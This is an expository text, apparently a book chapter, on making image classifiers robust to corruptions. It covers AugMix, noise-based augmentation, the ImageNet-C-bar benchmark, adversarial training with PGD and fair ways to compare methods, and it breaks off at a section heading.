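AugMix combines many mild alterations with an explicit penalty for inconsistent answers. For each training picture, it works as follows:

1. Pick three operations at random from a list that includes rotation, sideways shifts and posterising, which reduces the number of colours. Apply the first one, the first two or all three to the picture, at random strengths where the operation allows it.
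2. Do this three times, starting from the original each time, and blend the three results using random weights that add up to 1.
3. Blend the outcome with the original picture in a random proportion.
4. Repeat the first three steps to produce a second altered version.
5. Run the network on the original and both versions, and compute the loss from its three predictions.

The blending keeps the pictures recognisable. Applying many operations one after another also produces variety, but the result soon stops looking like a real photograph.

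The loss has two parts:

loss = (usual loss on the original) + λ · JS(p_0, p_1, p_2).

Here p_0, p_1 and p_2 are the network's predicted probabilities for the original and the two altered versions, and λ sets the weight of the second part. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three predictions disagree. To compute it, take the average prediction M = (p_0 + p_1 + p_2)/3, and then

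JS = ⅓ [ KL(p_0‖M) + KL(p_1‖M) + KL(p_2‖M) ],

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Suppose there are only two categories, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for the original and one version but 0.3 for the other. Then M is 0.7 and JS is about 0.19. If all three predictions agreed, JS would be zero. The label enters only through the original picture, and the altered versions affect training only through the penalty.

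Hendrycks and colleagues kept AugMix from overlapping with ImageNet-C by leaving out noise, blur, Cutout (which blanks out part of the picture) and changes to contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 68.4, compared with 80.6 for standard training, and its error on clean images fell from 23.9% to 22.4%. Its accuracy improved on all 15 corruptions, whereas the networks trained on Gaussian noise lost accuracy on fog and contrast.

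Part of this gain may come from how the networks were compared. The baseline mCE of 80.6 is weak, since Hendrycks and Dietterich had reported 76.7 for a ResNet-50 with the same clean error. The AugMix network also trained for 180 epochs, a number Hendrycks and colleagues give only for AugMix and AutoAugment.

In an experiment on CIFAR-10-C, a Wide ResNet with standard training mislabelled 26.9% of the corrupted pictures. Applying one random chain of operations to each training picture cut this to 17.0%, and adding the consistency penalty cut it further to 14.7%. Blending several chains gave 13.1% without the penalty and 11.2% with it. A single random chain therefore accounts for almost two thirds of the total improvement. More mixing does not always help, since adding Mixup, which blends different pictures, raised the error from 11.2% to 13.3%.

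Augmentation has benefits beyond accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over four networks, from 23.0 to 8.5 percentage points. On ImageNet-P, which contains sequences of gradually changing pictures, it lowered the mean flip rate from 57.2% to 37.4%.

### Noise patches, learned noise and DeepAugment

Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to only one random square of each training picture. Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, designed it to keep the benefit of noise training without the loss of clean accuracy. The noise can have a standard deviation of up to 1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, far more than Bishop's formula covers.

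For a ResNet-50 tested on 12 of the ImageNet-C corruptions without the extra JPEG compression, Patch Gaussian lowered the mCE by 12.8% relative to ordinary training. Without the three kinds of noise, the improvement was 3.1%. These figures imply that error on noise fell by about 42%, and that noise accounts for roughly four fifths of the total gain. Clean accuracy was 76.0%, compared with 76.4% for ordinary training.

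In a 2020 paper, Rusak and colleagues proposed learned noise, which replaces fixed Gaussian noise with a noise distribution that training adjusts to cause as many errors as possible. DeepAugment alters a network's internal representation of a picture instead of the pixels directly.

All of these methods follow the rule against training on the exact test corruptions, or come close to it, but the rule may be too weak. Mintun and colleagues trained small networks on different kinds of alteration and tested them on motion blur, which none of them had trained on. Colour changes did not help at all, but geometric alterations helped a lot, because blending several shifted copies of a photograph produces something that looks very like a blur. AugMix does this whenever it draws several sideways shifts.

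### Measuring similarity

To test whether resemblance predicts accuracy in general, Mintun and colleagues needed a way to measure it. They describe a transformation by its average effect on a network's activations. Let g(x) be the activations in the last hidden layer of a network trained only with ordinary cropping and mirroring. A transformation t then has the description

f(t) = mean over x of [ g(t(x)) − g(x) ],

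calculated from 100 pictures. Two transformations are similar if their descriptions lie close together. This avoids judging by eye, which is unreliable: uniform and salt-and-pepper noise look much alike to people, yet networks trained on one failed on the other.

An augmentation scheme generates many different transformations, so the next problem is how to measure the distance from a whole scheme to one corruption. The obvious choice is the distance between the average augmentation and the average corruption. Mintun and colleagues instead use the minimal sample distance, which takes only the closest augmentation:

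MSD = minimum over a in A of ‖ f(a) − mean over c of f(c) ‖.

Here A is a set of 100,000 transformations sampled from the scheme, and c ranges over 100 sampled versions of the corruption. Suppose that f had only two dimensions, the corruption lay at (4, 0), and a scheme produced three augmentations at (0, 3), (−4, 0) and (4, 1). The minimal sample distance would be 1, the distance from the corruption to the closest augmentation. The average of the three augmentations is about 4.2 units from the corruption, but this doesn't affect the minimal sample distance, which can be small even when most of the scheme is unlike the corruption.

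The researchers then took nine basic transformations, five geometric and four affecting colour, and built a training scheme from every possible subset, for a total of 2⁹ = 512 schemes. They trained a network with each scheme and compared the network's error on every CIFAR-10-C corruption with the scheme's distance from that corruption.

Schemes that came closer to a corruption generally had lower error on it. The rank correlation between distance and error, which equals 1 when both put the schemes in the same order, was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, including impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86). It was lower for pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Using a different network to describe the transformations gave much the same pattern.

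Augmentations tended to match the corruptions they resemble. Adding "solarise", which inserts bright pixels, brought a scheme much closer to impulse noise, and adding sideways shifts brought it closer to motion blur. Neither operation brought the scheme much closer to corruptions unlike itself. Among published methods, Patch Gaussian came close to the noise corruptions and also to glass blur, which randomly shuffles nearby pixels and so behaves much like noise.

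A correlation across schemes does not prove that resemblance lowers error, because a scheme with more operations is more likely to contain something close to any given corruption and may also improve training in other ways. The measure also fails in some cases, such as AutoAugment on fog, where distance did not predict error.

Batch normalisation may explain part of the link. Mintun and colleagues repeated the experiment without training on the augmented pictures, using them only to recompute a trained network's stored means and variances. The correlation weakened but remained strong. Augmentation may therefore help partly by giving the network statistics that suit corrupted pictures better, as recomputing them at test time does.

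### A few similar pictures are enough

An experiment with two corruptions supports using the closest augmentation rather than the average one. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur in different proportions, then tested them on impulse noise. As the share of noisy pictures fell, the average augmentation moved steadily away from impulse noise, but the error stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained the noise. The researchers suggest that networks are good at memorising rare examples.

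They found something similar with AugMix's alterations, without the consistency penalty. They sampled 100,000 alterations, sorted them by their distance from the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained networks on subsets of different sizes. About 1,000 randomly chosen alterations were enough to match ordinary AugMix training, which would have used around five million. Training on just the closest 100 or so beat the full method by only about one percentage point, even though every training picture had an alteration selected to resemble the test corruptions.

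Training on the alterations least similar to the test corruptions worsened performance by about five points. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because all the subsets came from the same scheme and differed in how similar they were to the test corruptions. It is not conclusive, because the least similar alterations may also be the most extreme, which could itself harm training.

These results explain how a broad augmentation scheme can protect against many corruptions at once. Protecting against each one takes only a small share of similar training pictures, and the unrelated pictures do little harm. This also makes fair testing harder. If a researcher removes blur from the augmentations but keeps an operation that occasionally produces it, the model may keep most of its advantage.

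### ImageNet-C-bar

If much of the gain on ImageNet-C comes from its corruptions resembling the training pictures, the gain should be smaller on corruptions that resemble those pictures less. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to test this. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online and assembled 100,000 candidate sets of ten. They considered only sets on which a network with ordinary training made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C, then kept the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance from ImageNet-C, each at five severities.

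The ten corruptions are blue noise, plasma noise, brown noise, Perlin noise, single-frequency noise, concentric sine waves, a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, sparkles, inverse sparkles, and the distortion from light passing through rippling water. The researchers decided how to select the corruptions before looking at how the augmented networks performed, so they did not choose them to make any particular method look bad.

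The table gives the error of ResNet-50 networks on both sets. Gains are relative to ordinary training, and the last column is the gain on the new set divided by the gain on ImageNet-C.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar (points) | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – | – |
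| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Stylised pictures | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| Learned noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good on ImageNet-C, but AugMix's gain on the new set is nearly five times Patch Gaussian's. The figures for learned noise and DeepAugment are less certain because each comes from a single pretrained network with different training settings, while the other figures are averages over five runs.

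The smaller version for CIFAR-10 gives the same ordering. Patch Gaussian lowered error by 10.0 points on CIFAR-10-C and by 3.3 on the dissimilar set, while AugMix lowered it by 15.9 and 11.1.

### Resemblance and breadth

The losses in the table are hard to explain by the new set being harder, because it was designed so that ordinary training does about as well on it as on ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness does not depend mainly on augmentation, and these did not do consistently worse on the new set. A small vision transformer, for example, had an error of 44.5% on ImageNet-C and 41.1% on the new set. The augmented networks' gains on ImageNet-C therefore seem to come partly from training on pictures that resemble its own.

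Even the remaining gains may be partly due to similarities between the new corruptions and the old ones. AugMix reduced error on blue noise from 68.6% to 43.2%, which accounts for almost half of its total gain on the new set. The researchers acknowledge that blue noise is conceptually similar to impulse noise and that their measure may not have captured this. Without blue noise and the checkerboard, average error is 57.4% for ordinary training, 57.2% for Patch Gaussian, 57.3% for AutoAugment and 54.3% for AugMix. Dropping corruptions after seeing the results is a biased way to score a method, but it shows how much the average depends on one or two of them.

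Training on distortions can also increase error. The network trained with learned noise had an error rate of 56.9% on the checkerboard and 75.5% on plasma noise, compared with 49.4% and 71.7% for ordinary training.

However, broad schemes help on corruptions unlike anything in ImageNet-C. DeepAugment with AugMix cut error by 9.4 points on the new set, and by about 7.6 points with the blue noise and checkerboard corruptions excluded. AugMix, DeepAugment and AutoAugment, which draw on varied transformations, kept more than half of their gains, while the two noise-based methods kept less. Mintun and colleagues attribute this to a varied scheme being more likely to produce something close to a corruption nobody anticipated.

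On this account, broad augmentation helps by making it more likely that some training images resemble the new corruption, so the two findings are compatible. Augmentation should then fail on corruptions unlike anything in training. The results for inverse sparkles fit this prediction, since even the best method, DeepAugment with AugMix, lowered error only from 76.7% to 74.3%. But resemblance does not explain why training on stylised pictures also lost two thirds of its gain on the new set, since a photograph repainted as a picture looks nothing like any ImageNet-C corruption. The researchers suggest that stylised training mainly helps with high-frequency corruptions, which are less common in the new set.

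Later methods have improved scores on the original benchmarks. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2022) argue in *VITA* that existing augmentation produces unrealistic pictures and therefore favours some types of corruption over others. Their method takes the difference between a picture and a slightly altered copy, adds it to another picture, and uses an image generator to make the result more realistic. Averaged over four networks, it lowered the error on CIFAR-10-C to 9.7%, compared with 12.5% for AugMix. This may be a real advance, but it was measured only on the benchmark's 15 corruptions, so we can't tell how much of the gain would carry over to dissimilar ones.

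### A fair comparison

A fair comparison needs a clean-trained baseline with the same architecture, training length and routine cropping as the augmented network. For example, AugMix improves mCE by 12.2 points, but the improvement would be 8.3 points if measured against the older ResNet-50 score of 76.7.

Researchers also need to disclose every transformation used in training, its strength, and any corruption they used to choose settings. Lopes and colleagues chose the strength and patch size of their noise by testing on Gaussian noise, which they describe as a way to avoid overfitting to the benchmark. But Gaussian noise is one of the benchmark's corruptions and closely resembles two others, so the settings were still partly tuned to the benchmark. To avoid this overlap, Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the Gaussian noise in the patches with uniform noise in their own comparison. This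 follows the rule against exact overlap, but uniform noise still resembles the benchmark's noise corruptions.

Results should be reported separately for three groups of corruptions: those used in training (seen), those that resemble them (similar), and those that do not (dissimilar). Only the dissimilar group is strictly held out. A clean-trained network should be scored on the same groups as a baseline for measuring the gain on each. If training on corruptions cuts error by 20 points on seen corruptions, 10 on similar ones and 1 on dissimilar ones, an average would hide how little it helps with dissimilar corruptions.

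Sorting corruptions into similar and dissimilar ones is the difficult part. The minimal sample distance gives an objective starting point if researchers calculate it before they see the scores. They should still look at the results for each corruption, as blue noise shows.

Mintun and colleagues compare augmentations to the training examples in ordinary machine learning, and corruptions to the test examples. There are very few of either. ImageNet-C has 15 corruptions, and several augmentation schemes use only about ten basic operations. With so little data, standard practice would be to choose settings on one set of corruptions and report results on another. Mintun and colleagues consider the four extra corruptions that come with ImageNet-C too similar to the main 15 for this purpose. Even a good score on dissimilar synthetic corruptions would not show how a network handles real photographs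 taken in bad conditions.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The next table applies the three-way split to LSS and BEVFormer, two of the systems in *RESBev*, the 2026 study of driving systems that trained on five disturbances and tested on five more. Each score is the area where the predicted and true vehicle positions overlap, as a percentage of the total area they cover together. The "similar" group contains darkness, a camera crash and the C&W attack. Darkness belongs there because the researchers darken and brighten images by the same operation, multiplying the pixel values. Snow and noise form the last group, though the simulated snow also lowers contrast, somewhat as fog does.

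| Disturbances | LSS | LSS with RESBev | BEVFormer | BEVFormer with RESBev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 47.0 |
| Seen in training | 10.0 | 29.0 | 23.4 | 38.8 |
| Similar | 9.0 | 29.2 | 24.4 | 39.7 |
| Less similar | 9.5 | 28.3 | 24.8 | 39.1 |

The gains from training-time augmentation carry over almost completely to new corruptions. For LSS, the gain is 19 points on corruptions seen in training, 20 on similar ones and 19 on the rest. On noise, the corruption least like anything in training, the gain is 19.6 points.

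This protection carries over far better than any method's did on ImageNet-C-bar, but *RESBev* does more than add distorted pictures to the training data. It attaches a module that predicts the current scene from the previous moment and the car's movement, then corrects the prediction using the current camera images, which may be corrupted. During training, the module learns to reproduce the features that clean images would have produced.

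The prediction from the previous moment probably explains most of the carry-over. Used alone, it raised LSS's average on the seen disturbances to 26.7, close to the full method's 29.0. With the full method, LSS scores between 28.2 and 28.4 on fog, brightness, lost frames, snow, darkness, noise and a camera crash, as expected if the current images contributed little. A car can often infer where other vehicles are from where they were a moment ago, whatever is wrong with the cameras, but this isn't possible with a single photograph.

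The main comparison also lacks a system trained on the same five disturbances without the extra module, so it does not isolate the effect of the distorted training data. The study is a good example of how to test on unseen disturbances, but weak evidence that augmentation alone protects against them.

The 2025 FastDINOv2 experiment provides more direct evidence. It used noise patches much like Patch Gaussian's, but with a newer architecture and training without labels. The gain on Gaussian noise was still more than ten times the gain on fog or contrast, so the augmentation again helped mostly against the corruption used in training.

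Some recent work addresses only known distortions. In *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026) use two copies of a pretrained vision transformer. One copy stays fixed and receives clean images, while the other receives distorted versions and learns, without labels, to produce the same internal features. The distortions are severe and include removing 90% of the pixels. After further training with labels, the method was more accurate than two alternatives in most of the settings tested.

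Alexis and colleagues train a separate network for each distortion and test it on the same distortion at the same strength, so all of their results are "seen" scores in the three-way split. These scores are useful to someone whose camera has a known fault, but they are not comparable with a clean-trained network's score on ImageNet-C, where every corruption is new to the network.

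## How does adversarial training compare with augmentation?

Augmentation uses transformations that a developer chose in advance, while adversarial training searches for a new worst-case change to each picture. The search makes training slower, and the changes it finds are far smaller than most corruptions. Adversarial training has still improved accuracy on corrupted pictures in some experiments, but it has lowered accuracy in others.

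### The objective and its cost

Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss when every picture has its worst permitted perturbation:

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ b.

Here θ is the network's weights, f_θ the network with those weights, x a training picture and y its label. L is the loss, and E is the average over the training data. The perturbation is δ, its size is ‖δ‖, and b is the budget. Researchers usually measure size either as the largest change to any one pixel value or as the total distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

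The inner maximum is too hard to compute exactly, so most researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). With a limit on the largest change, each round of training works as follows:

1. Start with a perturbation of zero, or a random one within the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss.
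3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step in that direction.
4. Move any value that has gone over the budget back to the limit, and keep all values within the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times.
6. Update the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed picture.

For example, with a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel value that moves up five times would end 10/255 above its original value, so step 4 limits the increase to 8/255. Only step 6 changes the network, using the same update as ordinary training, θ ← θ − s · ∇_θ L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where s is the learning rate and the gradient is averaged over the batch.

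Each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary weight update. Adversarial training with ten attack steps per update therefore takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, while training with one step takes about twice as much. In *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, one-step training took 1.3 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.8 hours for standard training. One-step training sometimes produces a network that resists the one-step attack but not attacks with more steps, although this is less of a problem with small perturbation budgets.

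### How far a corruption moves a picture

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values between 0 and 1. If fog replaces 30% of every value with a pale grey of 0.8, a value of 0.3 becomes 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.45, a change of 0.15. A common limit on adversarial perturbations is 8/255, or about 0.031, per value, so the fog changes this value by nearly five times the limit. If every value changed by 0.15, the Euclidean distance between the original and foggy pictures would be 0.15 × √3,072 = 8.3, compared with at most 1.7 for a perturbation within the limit.

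Blur hardly changes smooth areas, but it changes edges a lot. If it averages a dark value of 0.2 with a neighbouring bright value of 0.8, both become 0.5. That change of 0.3 is almost ten times the budget.

The training objective therefore does not guarantee robustness to fog or blur. Conversely, a network that is robust to corruptions may fail on much smaller adversarial changes. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) tested four small networks on seven sets of medical images. Their main network kept 92% of its clean score on average under five kinds of corruption, but only 18% under PGD attacks with budgets between 1/255 and 8/255. It ranked first of the four on corrupted images and second under PGD.

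### Errors in noise imply errors nearby

For random noise, there is a mathematical reason to expect the two kinds of robustness to be related. Ford and colleagues start with a linear classifier, which separates two categories with a flat boundary. If a network makes errors on a share μ of the noisy copies of a picture, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the distance from the clean picture to the boundary is

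d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹ is −2.33, so the boundary is 0.23 away. The noise itself moves a CIFAR-10 picture by about 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54. An adversarial perturbation can therefore cause an error at less than a twentieth of the distance.

The difference arises because random noise is spread over 3,072 directions, and only movement towards the boundary matters. An attacker can put the whole perturbation in that direction, where the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1.

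Image networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula still holds approximately. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the linear prediction. Training on Gaussian noise and adversarial training both raised the tolerable noise level and the distance to the nearest error, but noise training had more effect on the noise level and adversarial training had more effect on the distance.

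They also apply a theorem that holds for any classifier. If the classifier makes errors on 1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.1, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. The theorem applies to distances from noisy pictures, so only the experiments support the connection for clean pictures. Neither the theorem nor the experiments cover fog or blur.

One adversarially trained network was an exception. When recognising handwritten digits with pepper noise, which turns random pixels black, it was only 27.5% accurate, compared with 81.4% for a clean-trained network. Ford and colleagues think it had learned to turn each pixel fully black or white. That removes small perturbations, but it doesn't help when a pixel changes completely.

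Testing on noise can also expose adversarial defences that do not work. Ford and colleagues tested several defences that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A broken defence may still make a model more stable, though not necessarily more accurate. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that with adversarial logit pairing, a training method that other researchers had bypassed, a ResNet-50's answer changed 41% less often on sequences of gradually changing pictures.

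### Adversarially trained networks on common corruptions

Early studies disagreed about whether adversarial training improves accuracy on corruption benchmarks. In Ford and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C, average accuracy was 76.3% with clean training, 80.9% with adversarial training and 81.2% with moderate Gaussian noise added in training. Adversarial training did better than noise training on every kind of blur but worse on noise. Both lost accuracy on fog and contrast. Rusak and colleagues then found that adversarial training with a limit on the largest pixel change could greatly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C. A variant that uses a single perturbation for all images raised accuracy slightly.

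The size of the perturbation budget explains part of the disagreement. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* points out that earlier comparisons used publicly available networks without adjusting the budget. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C, accuracy was 73.8% at the usual budget of 8/255, slightly worse than standard training, and 82.7% at 1/255. A large budget lowers accuracy on clean images, and accuracy on corrupted images falls with it.

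The table gives more of the study's results, all as percentages. ImageNet-100 contains a tenth of the ImageNet categories, and calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy on corrupted images.

| Training | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: corrupted accuracy | CIFAR-10: calibration error | ImageNet-100: clean accuracy | ImageNet-100: corrupted accuracy | ImageNet-100: calibration error |
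|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 74.6 | 16.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 | 10.0 |
| Gaussian noise on half of each batch | 93.2 | 85.0 | 9.1 | 83.8 | 55.2 | 6.1 |
| Adversarial, limit on largest change | 93.3 | 82.7 | 10.8 | 86.5 | 47.7 | 12.4 |
| Adversarial, limit on total distance | 93.6 | 83.4 | 10.5 | 86.3 | 48.4 | 9.4 |
| Adversarial, inside the network | 93.1 | 84.1 | 9.9 | 86.5 | 48.8 | 9.1 |
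| AugMix | 95.0 | 88.6 | 6.5 | 88.4 | 59.3 | 1.9 |
| AugMix and adversarial, inside the network | 94.8 | 89.6 | 5.4 | 87.1 | 61.1 | 1.8 |

The method labelled "inside the network" perturbs the activations of several layers as well as the pixels. The researchers designed it as a less compute-intensive way to limit how different a perturbed picture looks, rather than how far its pixel values move.

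Adversarial training clearly helps on CIFAR-10, but on the larger ImageNet-100 images it gains only 0.2 to 1.3 points, which could be partly due to the random seed. AugMix is better on both datasets and loses almost no clean accuracy. It may do better partly because its augmentations resemble the test corruptions, which adversarial perturbations do not obviously resemble. Combining the two methods raises corrupted accuracy slightly further, so adversarial training provides some benefit that AugMix does not.

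The researchers tuned each method's main setting, such as the budget, for accuracy on the test corruptions, but they report that tuning on the four spare corruptions gave the same results.

The best total-distance budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.1, even though the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C move pictures roughly ten times as far or more. One possible reason such a small budget helps is that moving the boundary away from a picture in the most vulnerable direction also moves it away in other directions, as in the linear case.

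Another possible reason is that adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to its inputs in general. For a very small total-distance budget b, the worst-case loss is approximately

L + b · ‖∇_x L‖,

the ordinary loss plus a penalty on how quickly it changes with the pixels. This resembles the penalty that Bishop derived for small random noise. However, penalising the gradient directly gave only limited gains in the same study, so lower sensitivity near the original picture does not fully explain the improvement.

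Adversarial training and noise training also cover different distances from the original picture. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 places nearly every training picture about 2.8 units from the original, and the average loss at that distance does not measure the loss on closer pictures. This may be why a network trained only on noise of one strength overfits to that strength. Adversarially trained networks did not overfit in this way, probably because adversarial perturbations are much smaller.

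### Large budgets and test-time adaptation

Networks trained to resist strong attacks do worse on ImageNet-C. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) tested two adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks that were among the most attack-resistant available. The two networks' average accuracy was about 10 points below that of a standard ResNet-50. With test-time adaptation, they did about as well as the standard network. At the highest severity, they were about 10 points better.

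This suggests that the networks had learned features that survive corruption but could not use them properly without adaptation. However, with adaptation, adversarially trained networks did better than a standard one on CIFAR-10-C but worse on CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 categories. The networks also came from different research groups with different training settings, so adversarial training is not the only difference between them.

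Adaptation also creates a security problem, because an adapted network's answer for one picture depends on the others in the batch. An attacker can therefore change that answer without touching the picture itself. With ten malicious pictures in a batch of 200, Wu and colleagues made standard ImageNet networks give a chosen wrong answer for a chosen picture in more than 92% of trials. The attack worked much less often on adversarially trained networks when there were few malicious pictures, but with 32 it still succeeded more than 70% of the time. A developer who uses adversarial training for security could therefore undermine that security by using adaptation to close the gap on corruptions.

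### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that clean-trained networks are easy to fool because ordinary datasets contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can change. People cannot recognise these patterns, but a network trained only for accuracy benefits from using them.

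In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", Ilyas et al. slightly perturb a picture of a dog, for example, until a trained network classifies it as a cat. They then label the picture "cat", although it still looks like a dog to a person. They do this for a whole training set with randomly chosen new labels, so what people see in a picture no longer predicts its label. A new network trained only on these pictures nevertheless does well on ordinary test pictures with correct labels. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

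Ilyas and colleagues also made a training set intended to contain only robust features. A network trained on it in the ordinary way had some resistance to attack, which suggests that fragility depends on the data as well as the training method.

The main objection is that the experiment shows only that some perturbations contain useful patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that others are "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights without adding or removing any predictive feature. The theory does not account for these.

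The fragile features may also be more familiar to people than the original claim suggests. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things that people also recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A corruption that covers fine detail could then remove a cue the network depends on while leaving enough of the animal for a person to identify it. This would fit the results on small-scale detail in clean-trained networks, but the relabelling experiment did not test corruptions.

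### The loss of clean accuracy

If non-robust features help classify clean pictures, a network that learns to ignore them should lose clean accuracy. The size of the drop depends heavily on the budget. In the table above, adversarial training with a small budget lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 to 2 points on CIFAR-10 and by almost nothing on ImageNet-100.

Networks trained for strong resistance to attack lose much more accuracy on clean images. Wu and colleagues tested four such networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and found accuracies of 84.6% to 88.3%, compared with 94.8% for a standard network. On CIFAR-100, the range was 60.4% to 67.3%, compared with 78.8%.

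Test-time adaptation that also updates weights recovered some of this loss, raising the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained networks by an average of about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4 on CIFAR-100. One CIFAR-10 network improved from 88.3% to 93.1%. Another remedy, AdvProp, trains on both clean and adversarial pictures but uses separate batch normalisation for each. It reached 94.7% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 82.9% on corrupted ones, so most of the benefit for corruptions came without a large loss of clean accuracy. As of 2023, the trade-off remained substantial for networks that must resist strong attacks but was small for those trained only to handle corruptions better. These figures do not show how much clean accuracy the newest and largest networks would lose.

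### Adversarial weather

Another way round the problem of the small budget is to search for the worst snow or rain instead of the worst pixel changes. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, do this with an image generator G that has learned to add weather to clean pictures. A code z controls what the weather looks like, and the objective becomes

min over θ of E [ max over z of L(f_θ(G(x, z)), y) ].

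The permitted changes can now be large, because the generator keeps them looking like weather. The researchers compared three ways of choosing z: drawing it at random, drawing ten and keeping the one with the highest loss, and improving it with ten attack steps. They trained a small network on 19,610 clean pictures of traffic signs in 14 categories. Every method except clean training also used an altered copy of each picture.

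The table gives accuracy at the highest test severity, averaged over five training runs. The generator's weather was also at severity 5.

| Training | Accuracy in snow (%) | Accuracy in rain (%) | Extra work per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | below 70 | 57.9 | none |
| Ordinary adversarial training | below 70 | 54.0 | ten attack steps on the pixels |
| AugMix | about 55 | 29.7 | several random alterations |
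| Random generated weather | 76.1 | 59.2 | one use of the generator |
| Worst of ten generated versions | 76.2 | 59.5 | ten uses of the generator |
| Adversarial generated weather | 75.8 | 62.8 | ten attack steps through the generator |

The generator methods train on snow and rain, so their scores measure performance on corruptions seen in training. The other methods do not train on either kind of weather.

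Surprisingly, AugMix did far worse in rain than clean training. This may be partly because the researchers left out its consistency penalty, which had improved results in the original AugMix study. They also used a budget of 8/255 for ordinary adversarial training, which was too large to help with corruptions on CIFAR-10. These results therefore don't show how well either method would do if tuned.

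The generator methods improved calibration more clearly than accuracy in rain. Their average gap between confidence and accuracy was between 20 and 22 points, compared with more than 30 for clean and ordinary adversarial training and 54.6 for AugMix. Random generated weather improved accuracy in rain by only 1.3 points over clean training.

Training on milder generated rain worked better, even on the most severe test pictures. At training severity 2, models trained with random weather reached 66.1% accuracy in severe rain, and those trained with adversarial weather reached 70.2%. The researchers compared the best random and adversarial versions on accuracy and calibration in both snow and rain, and only this four-point gap was statistically significant. With five runs per method, the other three comparisons could easily have missed a small difference.

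Martínez-Martínez and colleagues recommend random generated weather when computing time is limited, because it uses the generator once per picture instead of searching for the worst case. In their measurements, it was faster than the other two generator methods but slower than ordinary adversarial training with ten attack steps. This is probably because the generator is slow to run compared with their classifier, which has only four layers. With a much larger classifier, each attack step would take longer, and random generated weather could become faster than adversarial training.

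## Does the test still work for models trained on web-scale data?

ImageNet contains few images with fog or heavy noise, so ImageNet-C mostly tests a network trained only on ImageNet under conditions that are new to it. Many newer image models train on hundreds of millions or even billions of pictures from the web, some of which are already blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. Such a model still fits the usual definition of clean-trained, because nobody corrupted the pictures deliberately. But the test also relies on the corruptions being new to the model, which is no longer true for models trained on this data.

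The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures. It classifies a picture by comparing it with a short description of each category, so researchers can test it on ImageNet's categories without training it further. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of similar size, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms. They easily found pictures resembling the noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. The search shows that such pictures exist, but not how common they are or how much they help a model.

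A high score on ImageNet-C could therefore come from features that carry over to new corruptions, from training on the same corruptions, or from both. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), a study of vision-language models, says that these models handle many common corruptions well, "presumably" because the training data contain so many of them. But the corruptions it identifies as more harmful include noise, blur and snow, which are also common on the web.

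### Filtering the training data

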